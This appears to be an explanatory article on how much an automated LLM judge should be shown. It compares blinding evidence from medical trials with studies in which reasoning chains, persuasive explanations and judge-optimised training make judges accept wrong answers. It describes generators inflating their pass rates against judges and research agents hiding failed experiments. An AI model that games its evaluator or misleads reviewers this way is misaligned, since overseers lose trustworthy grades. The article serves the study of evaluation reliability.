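# Restricting what an automated judge sees in order to reduce biased grading

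## What an automated judge is shown, and what blinding means

An automated judge is a language model that grades the output of another model or of a person. Developers use judges to score models on benchmarks, to supply feedback during training and, more recently, to assess research agents, which are models that plan and run experiments on their own. They use judges mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. The generator is the model whose output the judge grades, and the verdict is the label, score or preference that the judge returns.

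An automated judge's verdict should depend on the quality of the output, but it can also shift with other material in the prompt, such as the generator's name or its account of its own work. Information restriction means withholding some of the available material from the judge. Blinding is restriction that hides a fact expected to bias the verdict, such as who wrote the output. The term comes from medicine, where researchers have tried to measure how much blinding changes results.

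### How a language model grades an output

A judge receives a prompt and returns text. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) write the prompt as P = (T, I, [A], R). T is a description of the grading task. I is the item being graded, usually an instruction and the response to it. A is an optional reference answer with its score, and R is the rubric, which describes the requirements for each score. Their template asks the judge to write feedback based strictly on the rubric and then give an integer score from 1 to 5 in a fixed format that a program can extract.

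That procedure scores one output. In a comparison, the judge instead receives two responses to the same instruction and names the better one. Comparison introduces position bias, a preference for whichever response appears in a particular position. Scoring avoids that problem and works when there is nothing to compare against, but the score depends on how the scale is presented. Li and colleagues had judges score the same responses with the rubric listed from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. GPT-4o changed between 20 and 24 percent of its scores across four test sets, by a little over one point on average. The much smaller Qwen3-8B changed between 32 and 46 percent.

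Many judges return only "correct" or "incorrect". This is the easiest kind of verdict to analyse, and the definitions below use it.

### What a judge may receive

The template above has fields for a task, a response, a rubric and a reference answer, but a judge grading an agent's work may receive much more.

| Material | How it can inform the verdict | How it can bias the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the question or instruction | Fixes what counts as a good answer | May contain the asker's own opinion, or a hint of the answer they hope for |
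| Output | Is the thing under evaluation | Length, fluency and formatting can pass for quality |
| Measured outcome: the result of running a test, benchmark or experiment | Does not depend on the generator's own report | A good number can distract from a flawed method, or from a test that the generator exploited |
| Trace: the record of files opened and commands run | Allows a check on whether the work happened as claimed | A great deal of activity can look like care, and the generator's remarks may be mixed in |
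| Explanation: text in which the generator describes, justifies or assesses its output, including its reasoning chain | Can expose the step where an answer went wrong | Can make a wrong answer plausible |
| Author's identity | A track record is some guide to reliability | Invites deference to reputation, and self-preference: a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants |
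| Use of the verdict | Indicates how strict the grading needs to be | Can make the judge lenient or harsh for reasons unrelated to the output |
| Reference answer | Helps with questions the judge could not answer alone | Can penalise a good answer that takes another form, and passes on its own mistakes |

Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that reference answers make an automated judge's scores more accurate. When they added a reference answer labelled with the top score, the five judges they tested changed between 35 and 49 percent of their scores on the two test sets that supplied such answers. For four of the five, this affected scores more than any change to the rubric's order or numbering. Some of the changed scores may have moved closer to the human grades, but one cannot tell from a count of changes whether a judge used the reference well or merely anchored on it.

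A cue is information that may change the verdict but is not evidence of quality. Most rows of the table contain both cues and evidence. In an explanation, for example, a confident tone is a cue, while the arithmetic in the same paragraph is evidence.

### Notation and the two error rates

A convenient notation comes from Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Let q be a question, a the generator's answer and r its reasoning chain, the step-by-step text it writes before the answer. J(q,a) is the verdict of a judge that sees only the question and the answer: 1 if it accepts the answer as correct, 0 if it rejects it. J(q,a,r) is the verdict when the judge also sees the reasoning. The effect of showing the reasoning is

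ΔJ = J(q,a,r) − J(q,a).

For a single answer, ΔJ is +1 if showing the judge the reasoning changes the verdict from rejection to acceptance, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the verdict doesn't change. The effect of withholding the reasoning is −ΔJ, which is the verdict on the restricted material minus the verdict on the full material for the same output. The effects of showing or withholding any other item in the table are defined the same way.

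Both verdicts must be on the same output. If a judge grades one batch of answers with reasoning and a different batch without, the gap between the pass rates reflects both the effect of the reasoning and any difference in quality between the batches. The mean ΔJ can also be zero even when many verdicts change, for example when ten flip up and ten flip down. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, some verdicts will flip between two runs of an identical prompt, so a fair test also counts those flips.

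ΔJ records that a verdict changed and leaves open whether it changed for the better. For that one needs outputs whose correctness is already known. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Here are invented counts for 100 answers that one judge grades twice:

| | Accepts, seeing q and a | Rejects, seeing q and a | Accepts, seeing q, a and r | Rejects, seeing q, a and r |
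|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct answers | 51 | 9 | 57 | 3 |
| 40 wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 20 | 20 |

Without the reasoning, the false acceptance rate is 12/40, or 30 percent, and the false rejection rate is 9/60, or 15 percent. With the reasoning, they are 50 percent and 5 percent, so the judge has become much more lenient. Overall accuracy barely reflects this change, falling only from 79 correct verdicts to 77.

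Tu and colleagues report the same two mistakes as shares of all answers, under the names "overconfidence" and "conservativeness." To get error rates, a reader has to divide the first by the share of wrong answers and the second by the share of correct answers. A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. On a test where 95 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 95 percent of the time and has a false acceptance rate of 100 percent.

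### Blinding in medical trials

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients by chance to an experimental treatment or to a control, such as a placebo or standard care. An outcome assessor then decides how each patient fared. This is simple for death, but assessing the healing of a wound or the severity of angina takes judgement, and an assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment and hopes it works may see healing where a colleague would not. This is observer bias, and the remedy is to blind the assessor, which means keeping them from learning who had which treatment. Trialists also blind patients and healthcare providers, partly to prevent differences in behaviour and care between the groups. An automated judge has the same role as the assessor, so the evidence on assessors is the most relevant here.

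Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, searched for trials in which blinded and non-blinded assessors had rated the same outcome in the same or nearly the same patients. They obtained usable data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective.

For each trial they calculated the treatment's effect twice, as an odds ratio. The odds of failure in a group are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's. A value below 1 favours the treatment. They then took the ratio of the two results:

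ROR = OR(non-blinded) / OR(blinded).

An ROR below 1 means non-blinded assessors rated the treatment more favorably than blinded ones did. The pooled ROR was 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so non-blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent on average.

Disagreements about very few patients produced this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients, and removing the bias would have required reclassifying a median of 3 percent. Suppose, for example, that blinded assessors record 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls, an odds ratio of 0.67. Non-blinded assessors agree except on six treated patients, whom they count as successes. The odds ratio drops to 0.52 and the ROR is 0.77, although the assessors disagree about only 3 percent of the patients. A few disagreements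 can have this effect when they lean one way. In the real trials, the non-blinded assessors recorded 18 percent fewer failures than the blinded ones in the control groups and 35 percent fewer in the treated groups. Therefore, a developer cannot conclude that a piece of information is harmless just because a judge gives the same verdict on most outputs with and without it.

The single-trial ratios behind the average range from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared an oral drug with its intravenous version, the bias probably favoured the control. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor, because assessors' leanings vary unpredictably from trial to trial. They also blinded the raters who judged how subjective each outcome was, by having them work from copies of the trial reports with the comparisons between assessors blanked out.

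Eight years later, a larger study found no such effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, drew on 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis pools trials that address the same question, and each of these included some trials with blinding and some without. For blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes, 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials gave an average ROR of 1.01 (95 percent credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). The effect did not clearly grow as outcomes became more subjective. The team also found no average difference for blinding patients or healthcare providers.

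Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared different assessors of the same patients, whereas MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which also differed in their patients and in how they were run. Anything that tends to accompany blinding could therefore mask its effect in MetaBLIND. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues note that trials run under looser, everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would push the ratio back towards 1. Mistakes about which trials were blinded would tend to do the same. The method also leaves out fields where every trial uses blinding because researchers consider it indispensable. However, trials with two sets of assessors, like those Hróbjartsson and colleagues used, are rare, and it is unclear how far their results apply to ordinary trials. Moustgaard and colleagues called their finding surprising and recommended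 that trials keep blinding, where feasible, until somebody replicates the study.

The two estimates also conflict less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. An average exaggeration of 4 to 14 percent would be compatible with both. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later pooled three reviews of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and got 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they rated as moderate-certainty evidence. Twelve studies that compared separate trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), with low certainty. However, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, had already found a ratio of 1.01 across four studies of separate trials, which is consistent with MetaBLIND's null result. Those four studies combined objective and subjective outcomes, which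 would dilute any bias, but dilution can't explain MetaBLIND's result because its main analysis of assessors covered only subjective outcomes. The most reasonable reading is that knowing the treatment does bias some assessors, by an amount that depends heavily on the setting, and that the average exaggeration may well be smaller than 36 percent.

Developers of automated judges can measure the effect of blinding directly, without relying on estimates from medical trials. Grading the same cases with and without blinding is the more informative design, but it is rare in trials because it requires a second set of assessors. A developer can run the judge twice on the same output, and if the runs are separate, nothing from the first carries over to the second.

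### Withheld material can be evidence too

A medical assessor can tell whether a wound has closed without knowing which treatment the patient had, so hiding the treatment removes very little useful information. If the treatment works, knowing who had it would help the assessor guess correctly, but a trial that relied on such guesses would assume the effect it was meant to measure. Showing a judge the name of the model that wrote each answer creates the same problem on a benchmark. Strong models are more often correct, so a judge that uses the name may make fewer mistakes on individual answers, but the resulting ranking will partly reproduce the models' existing reputations.

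It is harder to decide whether to show a judge explanations and traces, because the same text can contain both evidence and a source of bias. Tu and colleagues found that reasoning chains often led weaker judges to accept wrong answers and sometimes helped stronger ones catch errors. Whether to hide such material depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the invented table, hiding the reasoning prevents 8 false acceptances and causes 6 extra false rejections. If c_A is the harm from a false acceptance and c_R the harm from a false rejection, hiding the reasoning is better when 8c_A > 6c_R, or when a false acceptance is more than three quarters as harmful as a false rejection. A check meant to keep faulty code from reaching users will usually meet that condition. A filter that selects scarce training examples may not, if discarding a good example is the worse mistake.

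A judge can sometimes infer information that has been withheld from it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which assessors had clearly become unblinded, for instance because X-rays showed the ceramic material of the experimental treatment. A model's habitual phrasing could similarly reveal that it wrote a response. Developers can also disclose information in stages instead of withholding it entirely. Under staged disclosure, the judge receives the material in a fixed order and gives a recorded assessment before each new piece arrives.

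## Showing or hiding the reasoning behind an answer

Tu and colleagues had judges grade the same answers with and without the reasoning, and found that reasoning chains often mislead weaker judges.

### How the comparison worked

Tu and colleagues drew 500 random questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions contains questions that depend on a single fact, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH500 contains harder competition problems. Most of the answers came from the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model family. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, also answered the questions from two of the datasets.

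For the factual questions, the generator wrote out its reasoning and then answered from memory in one or a few words. A judge in the answer-only condition might therefore see only "1958", while a judge in the other condition also saw the full reasoning. A separate model decided which answers were correct by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers, which the judges never saw.

Tu and colleagues tested ten judges. They call GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 strong because of their size and how well these models answer such questions themselves. The seven they call weak are the three Qwen3 models, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two versions of GLM-4.

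The prompt told each judge to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it was not. Tu and colleagues count "uncertain" as a rejection, so a judge that merely has doubts about a correct answer commits a false rejection. This probably makes the cautious judges look harsher than they would if asked to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".

### Error rates on Natural Questions

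Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2 percent of the Natural Questions sample correctly, which is 116 of 500 answers, and got the other 384 wrong. With the same model as judge and no reasoning on view, Tu and colleagues report 38.2 percent "overconfidence" and 3.6 percent "conservativeness". Both are shares of all 500 answers, so the error rates are:

false acceptance rate = 38.2 / 76.8 = 49.7 percent

false rejection rate = 3.6 / 23.2 = 15.5 percent.

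When the reasoning is shown, the same calculation gives a false acceptance rate of 65.8 / 76.8 = 85.7 percent and a false rejection rate of 1.0 / 23.2 = 4.3 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, showing the reasoning lowers the false acceptance rate from 22.0 / 76.8 = 28.6 percent to 5.8 / 76.8 = 7.6 percent and raises the false rejection rate from 2.2 / 23.2 = 9.5 percent to 10.2 / 23.2 = 44.0 percent. The table gives both rates for all ten judges. In each cell, the first number is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with reasoning.

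| Judge | False acceptance rate (%) | False rejection rate (%) | Agreement with reference answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 58 → 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 → 81 | 16 → 6 | 58 → 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 80 | 5 → 6 | 41 → 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 92 | 10 → 3 | 39 → 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 | 54 → 41 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61 → 83 | 3 → 1 | 52 → 36 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 → 57 | 25 → 15 | 79 → 53 |
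| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 74 → 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 63 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 76 → 84 |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. The label "weak" is a little misleading, because one of them, GLM-4-Z1-32B, had the highest agreement when judges saw only the answer. Seeing the reasoning tripled its false acceptance rate.

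More verdicts changed than these net changes show. Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it on 34.0 percent of all 500 answers, but its false acceptances rose by only 27.6 points. It must therefore have switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it on roughly another 6 percent.

Tu and colleagues give an example of each effect. In the first, the generator is asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. It places the song on the wrong album, then builds a coherent story in which a fan named Amanda Kessel took part in the shoot. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly, but weak judges that read the story accepted Kessel. In the second, the generator is asked when Toyota first came to the United States. It answers 1958, but its reasoning is hesitant and mentions that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer. Strong judges that saw this reasoning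 rejected 1958.

Tu and colleagues expected this kind of split by analogy with people, since a novice may believe a fluent explanation whose flaws an expert would notice. The evidence on people is more mixed. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), supporting arguments from a language model raised people's plausibility ratings of wrong answers, as one would expect, but lowered their ratings of correct ones. One suggested explanation is that arguing for something obvious makes it seem open to doubt.

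### Why agreement rises on GSM8K

On GSM8K, the weak judges agree with the reference answers much more often when they see the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's agreement rises from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but 94.0 percent of the answers it graded were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 94.0 percent.

Of the 500 answers, 470 were correct and 30 were wrong. Without the reasoning, Qwen3-8B rejected 112 of the correct answers and accepted 12 of the wrong ones. With it, the judge rejected 1 correct answer and accepted 26 wrong ones. Agreement rose because the sample contained so many correct answers that the 111 fewer false rejections outnumbered the 14 additional false acceptances. However, the false acceptance rate more than doubled, from 40 to 87 percent.

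Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set from MATH500, with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, which allows a cleaner check. On the full set, where 84.8 percent of answers were correct, showing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement slightly, from 85.0 to 86.6 percent. On the balanced set, it lowered agreement from 67.9 to 57.9 percent. The judge behaved much the same on both sets, with its false acceptance rate rising from just over half to about 85 percent. Qwen3-14B's agreement fell even further on the balanced set, from 80.0 to 56.4 percent. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, improving from 52.9 to 63.6 percent, mostly because it rejected fewer correct answers.

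### Did the strong judges use the reasoning well?

Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective and sometimes able to use the reasoning as evidence. Their best example is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Natural Questions. When it saw the reasoning, its false acceptances fell from 110 to 29 and its false rejections rose from 11 to 51, so its total errors fell from 121 to 80.

That is a real gain on this sample, but the mix of answers matters here, as it does on GSM8K. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge that becomes stricter will gain agreement. A judge that rejected every answer would reach 76.8 percent agreement, more than Claude's 75.8 percent in the answer-only condition. If the judges kept the same error rates on an equal mix of correct and wrong answers, showing them the reasoning would lower Claude's accuracy from about 81 to 74 percent and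 raise DeepSeek-V3.1's from 73 to 76 percent.

The gain also did not recur with answers from the larger Qwen3 models. Claude's agreement on Natural Questions stayed at 77.2 percent with Qwen3-14B's answers and fell from 73.0 to 70.4 percent with Qwen3-32B's. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B's answers, none of the three strong judges improved, and Claude fell from 84.6 to 78.4 percent. The two factual datasets, three Qwen3 generators and three strong judges give 18 comparisons with and without reasoning. Agreement rose in five, stayed the same in two and fell in eleven. DeepSeek-V3.1 accounted for four of the five rises, and GPT-4o never improved.

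Reasoning from a better generator, DeepSeek-V3.1, misled every judge that read it, including strong ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4 percent of its Natural Questions sample correctly. With the reasoning shown, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17 to 87 percent, and its agreement with the reference answers fell from 88.0 to 51.6 percent. Claude's false acceptance rate rose from 12 to 63 percent, and its false rejection rate from 8 to 22 percent. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, a judge that is accurate with one generator's reasoning can fail with a generator that writes more convincingly.

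DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 94 percent of its own wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. Self-preference may not be the cause, because Qwen3-8B accepted 91 percent of the same answers. A separate experiment also suggests a cause other than self-preference. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4 percent of its own answers when it assessed them immediately after answering, 61.7 percent when it acted as a separate judge that could see the reasoning, and 53.7 percent when it acted as a separate judge that could not.

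### What in the reasoning changes the verdict

To find out which features of a reasoning chain matter, Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions. The sentences were true but irrelevant to the question, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days", so they interrupted the argument without introducing an error. They then made some of the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They also compared inserting the sentences at the start of the reasoning with inserting them at the end. The answers did not change, and 44.8 percent were correct. The table gives the share of answers that each judge accepted.

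| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Four true sentences at start | Four true sentences at end | One of the four false, at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency and factuality both drive verdicts, but the evidence for fluency is much stronger. Four true sentences at the start lowered GPT-4o's result by 30 points, and making one of them false lowered it by another 5. Further false sentences had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted 8.6 percent of answers in the condition labelled as having two false sentences and 23.4 percent in the one labelled as having four. Labelling errors may partly explain this, because the printed text for "three" contains four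 false statements and the text for "all" contains three.

"Fluency" may also be the wrong name for what changed, because the inserted sentences read well but make the reasoning less relevant. A judge could reasonably take a stray remark about the Pacific Ocean as a sign that the generator had malfunctioned, but that would be a poor reason to reject the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0 percent of answers in a set where 44.8 percent were correct, so it must have rejected at least 97 percent of the correct ones. The strong judges were the most affected, which does not fit well with the idea that they treat reasoning as evidence about the answer.

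The same insertion generally had more effect at the start than at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who finds an error early and then distrusts the rest.

Newer judges are similarly sensitive to whether an explanation fits. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about images. Each question came with a proposed answer and either no explanation or one of several kinds. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. A plain justification raised the average false acceptance rate from 57.6 to 70.3 percent, and a reasoning chain raised it to 71.4 percent. Explanations that the generator was told to make persuasive raised it no more than plain ones did. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also rejected fewer correct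 answers.

Cai and colleagues then asked whether explanations made the judges worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones or simply more willing to accept. For this they used signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates the two. With F_A for the false acceptance rate and F_R for the false rejection rate, their measures are

d′ = z(1 − F_A) − z(F_R)

c = ½[z(1 − F_A) + z(F_R)].

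Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates correct from wrong answers better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average and reasoning chains lowered it by 0.45, but neither clearly changed d′.

The same formulas apply to Tu and colleagues' results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Natural Questions, c rises from about −0.4 to 0.6 and d′ falls from about 1.9 to 1.6. By these measures, the reasoning made Claude much stricter and, if anything, slightly worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, c falls from about −0.5 to −1.4 and d′ from 1.0 to 0.7, so it became more lenient and also worse at distinguishing them.

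As a control, Cai and colleagues attached reasoning from a different question in the same field. All 14 judges became stricter, and the share of correct answers they rejected rose by 30.7 points. Generic text that gave no specific support for the answer made them very slightly stricter. Both results fit what Tu and colleagues found when they inserted reasoning. Coherent reasoning that supports an answer makes most judges more likely to accept it, and reasoning that is clearly out of place makes judges less likely to accept it, whether or not the answer is correct.

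Two recent judges differed from the average result. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when it saw explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna improved more clearly with plain explanations, as its false acceptance rate fell from 72 to 62 percent and its false rejection rate fell from 23 to 17 percent. This is the best evidence in either study that a judge can benefit from an explanation, though explanations raised GPT-5.6 Luna's false acceptances on a second set of images.

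### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

To save computation, Tu and colleagues had every judge answer without first working through the problem, which they list as a limitation. A judge that can reply with only one word has little opportunity to check a long argument, so this format could have caused some of the harm they measured.

The available evidence suggests that letting the judge reason first would not remove the effect. When Cai and colleagues tried this, along with several numeric rating scales, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 under the original procedure. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested models as graders of computer-use agents, reasoning before the verdict improved accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest judge and 0.4 points for the strongest. That is a different task and does not measure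 susceptibility to explanations, but it gives little reason to expect a large reduction in the effect.

Being able to answer a question correctly only partly protects a judge from being misled by a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues assembled 70 easy questions that their judges answered correctly 93.2 percent of the time, and paired each with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges rejected 84 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77 percent when they saw a persuasive one.

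### The case for going beyond the answer

Despite these results, Tu and colleagues argue that evaluation needs to move beyond showing judges only the answer. They reason that a judge that sees only a short answer may lack the information to assess it, and that reasoning chains supply more information, which strong judges can sometimes use. They do not recommend showing reasoning to today's judges without further precautions, and they call for better judges that assess reasoning critically. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they are more cautious still, writing that it is essential to examine how models interpret reasoning.

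Their first premise holds up, since judges that saw only the answer accepted between 19 and 77 percent of the wrong answers on Natural Questions. Hiding the reasoning therefore leaves a serious problem in place. It is less clear that reasoning chains supply the missing information. On the factual datasets the generator worked from memory, so its reasoning contains recollections and guesses but no source that a judge could consult. The reasoning can still help when it expresses uncertainty, as it did about Toyota, but when it states a false recollection confidently, it only repeats the error. On the balanced MATH500 set, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 95.7 to 90.0 percent when it saw the steps, even though mathematical reasoning should be more useful because a judge can check each step.

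Tu and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties. First, developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, so a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning, and a judge that finds the flaw may wrongly reject the answer. Second, checking a chain of steps generally takes more ability than checking one answer, so a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it reliably.

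Their results support hiding the reasoning by default when a judge decides whether a short answer is correct, at least for judges like these ten, but there are exceptions. A developer who mainly feared false acceptances would prefer to show Claude the reasoning behind Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, but to hide DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning on the same kind of question. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge on the particular generator, then choose based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

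### Training a generator against its judge

Tu and colleagues' set-up did not reward generators for convincing the judge. Optimising a generator to do so, or deliberate manipulation, could make the problem worse. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's reasoning text, while keeping its actions and their results fixed, sharply increased judges' false acceptances.

Training can have a similar result without anyone writing misleading text on purpose. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a model trained on its own verdicts. The model writes four answers to each training question and grades them without a reference answer. For each question, the procedure pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and trains the model to prefer the accepted one. If the verdicts track correctness, the model should become more accurate.

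Zhou checked this by testing whether the final answers exactly matched GSM8K's answer key, which was never shown to the judge or used in training. The main run used Qwen3-4B, which had to return a final answer and a brief trace of its working in a format that suppressed longer reasoning. Zhou chose this format to keep accuracy low, so that there would be wrong answers the judge might approve.

After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8 percent of the model's answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6 percent. The model's accuracy fell from 20.9 to 20.2 percent over the same period. The model would have seemed nearly perfect to someone who saw only the judge's verdicts, even though about four in five of its answers were wrong.

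If α is the generator's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

α(1 − F_R) + (1 − α)F_A,

which adds the correct answers it accepts to the wrong ones it accepts. Subtracting α gives the gap between apparent and true accuracy:

gap = (1 − α)F_A − αF_R.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − α, the share of wrong answers, and reaches that limit only if the judge accepts every answer. The limit was 0.79 before training, and the gap was 0.74 after training. The same identity holds in Tu and colleagues' data, where the gap is "overconfidence" minus "conservativeness". For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on Natural Questions, the gap is 65.8 − 1.0 = 64.8 points.

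A pass rate can rise in this way because the judge becomes more lenient or because the answers become more convincing. To separate these causes, Zhou gave the original, unchanged judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, its false acceptance rate rose from 65 to 89 percent. The later wrong answers were shorter and more cleanly structured, with faulty arithmetic. In another control, Zhou kept the training method but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap then barely moved and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not the training method itself.

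The new errors were also harder to detect for judges that were not used in the training. The false acceptance rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48 to 57 percent, and that of Gemma-3-12B from 76 to 92 percent. Even when Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55 percent of the wrong answers passed in the best of three runs, and 65 percent on average. A panel of judges gives limited protection if the same features make an answer look right to all of them.

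Making the judge produce its own answer worked far better. Telling it to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain left the false acceptance rate at 71.9 percent. The rate fell to 1.2 percent when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and the procedure accepted only matches, even though the judge could see the generator's answer throughout. Withholding the generator's answer gave almost the same result, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

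Zhou argues that a judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate. That error rate was about 7 percent here. The judge told to recompute had a false acceptance rate of 71.9 percent, which is evidence that it was not working independently of the answer it was shown.

The order of steps may not account for all of the improvement. The successful procedure also accepted answers based on an exact match instead of the judge's own score. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, which left little room for a full solution. The study also does not isolate the effect of the reasoning text, because the ordinary judge always saw the reasoning and the answer together. A judge that saw only the final answer might also have passed many of these errors.

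The gap depends heavily on how often the generator is wrong. When Zhou allowed full reasoning and accuracy was between 76 and 88 percent, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. With Gemma-3-12B as the generator, three of five training runs inflated the judge's pass rate. The remedy also has limits, since the judge must be able to solve the problem. On a coding benchmark, Zhou had a judge choose the best of 16 programs for each problem and compared its approval with hidden unit test results. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B but rose from 59 to 64 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Exact matching also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which essays and research proposals lack.

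## Research agents graded on measured results

A program can often test what a research agent has built, even without an answer key. If an agent proposes a new way to train a model, a developer can train the model that way and measure how it performs. The grade then depends on that measurement, so the agent's explanation of its work doesn't affect it.

Nobody appears to have published a study that graded the same research outputs once with the agent's explanation and once on measured outcomes alone. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a related experiment in which some reviewers would read a traditional manuscript and others would read a package generated from the code.

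The closest existing result is in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which tested a classifier that looks for four kinds of flaw in the work of automated research systems. Its accuracy was close to chance when it had only the finished paper, but significantly higher on all four flaws when it had access to the logs and code. One of these flaws is post-hoc selection, in which a system runs many experiments and reports only the ones that came out well. The paper can look sound because it omits the other experiments, which are listed in the log. In *GroundEval* (2026), two judges gave an agent's account of a search 0.90 and 0.85, but it scored 0.273 when checked against the trace. These results show that a write-up alone is a poor basis for grading research, but not whether a judge that already has the records would do better without the write-up.

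### April 2026: a score from a remote server

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 that graded research agents on measured outcomes. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

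The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let P_weak be the accuracy of the weak teacher, P_strong the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and P the accuracy it reaches with the method under test. Then

PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75 percent recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.75. A method that does no better than the teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as training on correct labels scores 1.

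The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chat responses, where the model has to predict which of two responses is preferred. Wen and colleagues removed all the labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent sent its model's predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned a PGR. The server scored only these predictions, and the agents wrote up their findings just for one another, on a shared forum.

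Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. In the invented example above, those scores correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent accuracy.

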